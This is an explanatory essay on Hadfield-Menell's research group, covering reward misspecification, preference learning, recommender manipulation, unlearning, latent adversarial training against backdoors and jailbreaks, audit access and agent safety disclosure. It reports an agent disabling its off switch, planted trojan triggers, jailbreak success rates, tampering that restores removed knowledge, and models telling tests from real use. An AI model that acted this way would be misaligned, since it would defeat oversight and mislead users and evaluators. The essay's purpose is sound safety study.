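One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything its goal leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. This meets the safety baseline that Hadfield-Menell, in his interview with AI2050, called "no robot assistance". But the result may be no better than that baseline. At (2, 8), for example, the robot cannot increase x₁ without reducing x₂, so it does nothing.

The rule is also hard to implement, since nobody can list everything that should stay as it is. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed Attainable Utility Preservation instead, which penalises an action for changing the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects such as wedging a crate into a corner, but a version that did not plan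 ahead still disabled its off switch. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's strength during use and provides guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

The other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This fails if the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one, because the only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up omitted attributes only as far as doing so improves the proxy. The human tells it to pursue whatever she currently values most at the margin. At (2, 8), another unit of x₁ is worth about 1/2 to her and another unit of x₂ about 1/8, so she asks for x₁. At (5, 5) the two are worth the same, and she stops. Hadfield-Menell told Imbue that such a proxy has to define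 only "local directions of improvement", not what she wants in the long run.

Combining the remedies leads to the best feasible state. At each step, the proxy covers the attributes the person values most and least at the margin, and all other attributes stay fixed.

To update the goal, the human must be able to see the state of every attribute, including those she could not put into the goal, and she must react before the robot has moved far. The robot must also let her change its goal, which brings back the off-switch problem. If the omitted attribute changes slowly or is hard to observe, as with trust or mental health, I expect the correction to come late even if everyone involved is trying to make it.

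### How people fill the gaps

Contracts between people have the same weakness. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield, draws on decades of research in those fields to explain why. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Drafters cannot foresee every case, writing down those they do foresee costs money, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. Designers of reward functions face similar problems, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

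Economists have found that it can be better to weaken the reward for a measurable task when other parts of the job are hard to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has reason to neglect whatever the tests miss, so a fixed salary may serve her pupils better. By the same reasoning, designers who can't reliably reward a self-driving car for driving considerately may need to weaken its reward for speed.

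The larger difference between people and machines is in what guides them beyond the contract. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she could lose money or her job if she broke it, and she would feel bad. Law, custom and conscience cover what the contract leaves out. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has none of these, so it knocks the vase over.

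A rule against side effects would not fully replace community norms, because whether a side effect matters depends on the setting. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the vase does not matter unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict what a community would condemn and count that predicted condemnation as a penalty.

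Language models have weakened the first half of this contrast, because their training text is full of human norms. The second half still holds, because a system can predict that people will disapprove without giving their disapproval any weight. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the contract argument to these models, on the ground that nobody can specify the right reward for every input and output.

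Predicting norms may also be harder when they are new. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests this with 48 arbitrary rules, such as an unstated requirement to write more than 400 words, which a model has to infer from a community's interactions. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argued that such "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on welfare, make a system of norms more robust and easier to read. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) considers machines that deal with one another. It proves that in games where the agents can observe everything, a rich enough set of formal contracts makes every equilibrium socially optimal.

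### When people want different things

A single goal also leaves something out when it has to represent many people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that serves several people, who may then have reason to mislead it about what they want.

RLHF runs into this problem because it usually fits one reward function to the judgements of many raters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or which instructions she followed. They prove that, if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others.

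Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 60% of the vote against each rival, so it scores 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages to 0.7, so B wins even though most raters prefer A to either alternative. If the three falsely rank B last, its score drops to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins.

Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The chatbot learns to omit the grants, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the students who need them. No method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone in every such case. Giving more weight to strong feelings is also dangerous because it favours whoever has the most extreme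 preferences.

They propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its learned distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

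The gain came from caution, as in inverse reward design. Without that caution, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time. The tests covered only the reward model, not a chatbot trained with it. A wide distribution reveals a disagreement, but someone still has to decide whose view should prevail.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, separates problems that better practice could fix from fundamental ones that need something beyond RLHF. The survey puts finding representative raters in the first group and representing a diverse society with a single reward function in the second.

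RLHF, a later stage of training, makes the second problem worse. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that RLHF raises the odds in favour of the majority's answer to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers, the odds are 4 to 1. If β is 0.1 and the original model gave both answers equally often, the odds become 4¹⁰ to 1, so the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

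The penalty keeps the model close to the original and keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues control these two effects with separate settings. The exponent becomes 1/α, where α controls variety, and α = 1 would reproduce the 80–20 split. Answer quality falls when α is high, partly because some disagreement among raters is noise, and an intermediate value worked best. That value may not help minorities much, since doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 still leaves the majority's answer with 99.9%.

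The benefits were clearer in problem-solving. Given 128 attempts at each hard grade-school math problem, a 7-billion-parameter model did 10% better than one trained the standard way, because it tried more varied approaches. The standard method was best on easy and medium problems.

### Recommender systems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that chooses posts and videos for people, which combines these difficulties. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. When the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of the four goals.

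The loss in this example is limited, however, whereas the loss in the theorem is unlimited. The four attributes count equally and their squares can sum to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement drives the other two attributes to zero, which leaves a total of about 14.1. That is lower than the total for a feed that began with high diversity and well-being.

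Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that richer ways of stating goals would let a company such as Facebook specify the kinds of content it wants to recommend, instead of relying on behavioural feedback. In 2021 he saw "inklings" of platforms moving that way. He also pointed out that deployed systems are already continually adjusted, which the remedy of updating the stated goal requires.

But a recommender can also change what its users want. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that maximises engagement over the long term has reason to move people towards them. An assistance game with a fixed θ cannot represent this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking for it before deployment:

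1. Train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, so that it predicts how their tastes develop.
2. Use it to simulate the same users under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", such as how their tastes would have developed with randomly chosen content.
4. Penalise the recommender for choosing items that appeal to users' new tastes much more than they would have appealed to the safe ones.

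In simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove users' tastes towards a single point. A recommender that considered only immediate engagement also did this, but less. On the team's measure, the long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a system trained with the penalty. The penalised system still generated engagement.

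All the users were simulated, and the method needs a correct account of how people choose given their tastes. The baseline is also debatable. Random content is a rough stand-in for having no recommender, but a person who discovers a love of opera through a good recommendation has also moved away from that baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will sometimes block harmless changes. Hadfield-Menell told AI2050 that he works on manipulation because it threatens informed consent. He expects systems to use whatever statistical patterns raise their score, and so to act in ways people would call manipulative, unless designers penalise manipulation.

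## Testing whether harmful abilities have been removed from language models

Penalising a behaviour, as RLHF does, can stop a system from showing an ability without removing it. Language models learn some dangerous things from web text, and developers then train them to refuse certain requests. The knowledge often stays in the network, where an unusual prompt or further training can bring it back. Hadfield-Menell's group studies how to tell whether an ability is gone and how to remove it more thoroughly. Stephen Casper, his former student, led or co-wrote much of this work. It grew out of the Algorithmic Alignment Group's research on interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. That research includes a 2023 paper on why language models' answers disagree with their internal representations of what is true.

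### Forgetting Harry Potter

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or ability. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) reported an early test on a harmless subject, the Harry Potter books. They further trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on text about Harry Potter in which generic words replaced the names and terms specific to the books. They then had the model continue passages about Harry Potter and used GPT-4 to rate how much the continuations drew on the books. This "familiarity" score was 77% lower than the original model's. They released the altered model and invited others to find out what it still knew.

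Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, suspected that the familiarity score overstated how well the method worked. A model scores high on it by using Harry Potter terms, which this model had been trained to avoid, so they asked it trivia questions instead. It did almost as well as the original model when the questions offered two possible answers, and slightly better when it had to supply a short answer. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the model's internal activations. On easy questions, the probes worked as well on the "unlearned" model as on the original.

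The unlearned model was less familiar with Harry Potter than the original model in every test, including those in Spanish and Russian. Telling the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter did not lower its score as much. But the unlearned model had also become less familiar with related subjects, such as English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. Eldan and Russinovich had found little damage to general knowledge, but had not tested closely related topics. The training seems to have changed the model's vocabulary more than the facts it knew. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) later automated the search for leftover knowledge and applied it to four unlearning methods.

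### Latent adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. This fixes only the kinds of failure they find. A model may also have a trojan, or backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted in its training data. The trigger could be any phrase, so testers are unlikely to type it by chance.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, searched inside the network instead. Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits the network at one of its layers. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The second part, g, turns the activations into an output. Training then repeats two steps:

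1. An inner search finds the change δ to the activations, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the output worst.
2. An outer step keeps that change in place and adjusts the network's weights, θ, so that the output is good anyway.

In symbols, the objective is:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the desired output for the example xᵢ, and the loss L measures how far the actual output is from yᵢ. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds δ to the input.

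The argument for LAT is that networks condense their input, layer by layer, into more abstract features, so many inputs that cause the same failure may produce similar activations. The inner search can reach those activations even if nobody knows an input that produces them.

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a certain activation exceeds 1. Ordinary prompts put the activation between 0 and 0.4, and a secret phrase pushes it to 1.3. If ε is 1, the search can raise 0.4 to 1.4, which exposes the fault and lets training correct it, but if ε is 0.5, the search reaches only 0.9 and the fault stays hidden. Nobody knows the threshold in a real network, and Casper and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to choose ε. The choice of layer also matters.

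They planted eight trojans in each of their models, then trained on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random disturbances. In an image classifier, LAT gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness, both to the trojans and to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. In a classifier that detected descriptions of injuries, its advantage over adversarial training was only about 1%. In text generation with Llama 2, LAT removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one set of clean data but worse with another. Under some settings, all three methods made a trojan more entrenched. The first paper therefore gave only weak evidence that LAT removes unknown triggers from language models.

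### Aiming at a known harm

The inner search in that version looks for the perturbation that pushes the model furthest from the right answer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead search for the perturbation δ that brings the output closest to a particular bad answer ỹ, such as compliance with a harmful request, by minimising L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ). The outer step trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. Developers need examples of the harmful behaviour, so this method gives up part of the original aim of covering failures nobody thought of, but they still don't need to know which prompt or trigger would cause it.

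| Task | Without targeted LAT | With targeted LAT | Cost on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (Llama 3) | Attacks succeed up to 14% of the time | Up to 7% | 2.6 points |
| Removing hidden triggers (five models) | Little or no improvement | Large improvement in all five | Under 1 point |
| Unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity | A little retraining recovers 75% of the lost score | 60% | 1.2 points with one of two methods |

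The gain in refusals isn't all due to LAT, because that model was also adversarially trained on its word embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of text. On Llama 2, the same combination matched or beat a strong competing method on all but one measure and used less than 1/700 of the training computation. People could still find prompts that got past the Llama 3 version.

The result on hidden triggers is the most impressive. Another team had planted the triggers, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models without knowing what they were and with only a rough idea of the behaviour they set off. Standard preference training barely helped, and it strengthened the trigger in one model, but adding LAT worked every time.

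Targeted LAT also made the Harry Potter unlearning more thorough, but lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Sheshadri and colleagues still call unlearning methods "surprisingly brittle", and the last row of the table shows that LAT slowed the return of the knowledge but did not prevent it. All of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Does removal last?

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2025) found that people who can modify a model can easily restore knowledge that leading unlearning methods had suppressed.

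Even complete removal of the knowledge might not be enough. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge from capability in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a survey co-written by Casper but not Hadfield-Menell. A fact can be fairly local, but a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless. A model that no longer knows particular security exploits may still understand programming well enough to work them out again, and removing the programming knowledge too would ruin the model for ordinary work.

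Dual-use knowledge raises a further problem because its danger depends on who is asking. Details of a software vulnerability help a defender as much as an attacker, and a model that cannot recognise vulnerabilities may also write insecure code. Barez and colleagues therefore think unlearning is best suited to privacy, where the task is to remove identifiable pieces of data. Their argument about capabilities is persuasive, but it relies more on examples than on measurements of how often models rebuild what unlearning removed.

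The strongest evidence for durable protection comes from models that never learned the harmful material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that did not involve Hadfield-Menell, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A keyword filter let through more than 90% of documents and flagged the rest. The stricter version removed every flagged document, while a milder one used a small classifier to review some of them and keep those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

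The team tested the models on biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test. Their other abilities did not measurably suffer. The filtered models also withstood further training on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related biology text, more than ten times as much as methods applied after training could withstand. Even retraining on harmless, unrelated text quickly eroded circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

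Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given later, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. A developer who recognises a danger only after training would have to retrain the model from scratch to filter it out.

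The study also leaves open Barez and colleagues' question of whether a much more capable model would work out the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to keep, because it tested small models that were not trained to be competitive. More generally, *TamperBench* (2026) describes safeguards' resistance to tampering as still fragile after dozens of proposed defences.

### What auditors need to see

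If suppressed abilities don't show up in a model's answers, an auditor who can only ask it questions may miss them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, with Hadfield-Menell as a co-author, distinguish three main kinds of access:

- **Black-box access** lets auditors send inputs and see outputs.
- **White-box access** lets them examine the weights and activations and train the model further.
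- **Outside-the-box access** covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

Querying a model can prove that it has a flaw, but no finite number of queries can rule one out. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Suppose an auditor wants to test whether a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, she can collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. With white-box access, she can check whether the user's politics can be read from the model's activations. If they can't, she has much stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to them. She can also train the model further to uncover dormant abilities, and use the developer's records to trace where a problem came from.

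The main objection is that auditors could leak a model, which would expose trade secrets and might give dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model without taking a copy. A developer could run the auditors' analyses on its own servers and return the results, or let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts and laws could require auditors to keep secrets and remain independent, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own staff may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

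This is a good answer in principle, but some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built an interface that is both flexible and secure enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, because it is simple, shows how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks, and then considers when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues agree on that minimum, but the two papers differ over how often it is enough.

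Later evidence favours giving testers deeper access to the most capable models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, whose writing team included Casper, that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model's good behaviour when questioned in a test is therefore weaker evidence that it will behave well in real use.

### What companies disclose

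Outsiders often have little safety information when they ask for access to an AI system. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), including Hadfield-Menell, compiled a public database of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. They found that developers shared plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety.

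The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents. Only four have published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Cambridge led this edition, with researchers from MIT and elsewhere. The team gave companies four weeks to correct its entries, and 23% of them had replied by publication, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Some companies may have run tests that they did not publish, so the index measures disclosure and can't show how safe the agents are. The missing documents matter most for agents that browse the web, which are highly autonomous and give users few chances to step in.

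Governments deciding how much evidence to demand before they act face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Algorithmic Alignment Group addressed this dilemma in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Casper, David Krueger and Hadfield-Menell. The findings on audits and disclosure suggest one such pitfall. When companies hold most of the evidence and publish little of it, governments can't infer much about the risk from a lack of proven harm.

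Releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, is especially hard to reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use and block certain requests. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. But publication also benefits the public by letting independent researchers study the model and by spreading power more widely. The group's *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), by Casper, Kyle O'Brien, Hadfield-Menell and others, covers unsolved technical problems in managing these risks. According to *TamperBench*, the best open models trail closed ones by only several months, so safeguards that survive tampering must be developed quickly to be useful.

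### Casper's case against alignment research

Casper, who finished his PhD in 2026 and is joining the Harvard Kennedy School, still works on such safeguards. But in 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he personally would like to halt research on making superintelligent systems pursue their creators' goals.

He thinks alignment helps mainly when the people in charge are careful and well-meaning, and he expects most harm to come from people who aren't, or from AI's wider effects on society. He pointed to several incidents in 2025, including a version of ChatGPT that flattered users to a dangerous degree, and said researchers had understood the causes by the end of 2023. He also believes alignment gives companies a respectable reason to keep building whatever they like, which he calls "safety washing".

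Casper's most serious charge is that if alignment research makes each powerful system less risky, companies may deploy so many more of them that the total risk rises. He draws on the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because they made steam power cheaper. If research halves the risk per system, for example, total risk rises only if companies deploy more than twice as many. Casper finds this plausible for AI but offered no estimate.

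Casper exempts research that only reduces what a system can do, including his own work on suppressing dangerous capabilities. The exemption is hard to defend on the Jevons argument alone, because a safeguard that makes an open-weight model look safe to publish also gives developers less reason to withhold it, and may lead to more releases. A stronger defence is that a model without a dangerous ability is less useful to a malicious or careless owner, whereas an aligned model does what its owner wants. Hadfield-Menell still calls his own work alignment, but he means something broader than the obedience to creators that Casper wants researchers to stop pursuing.
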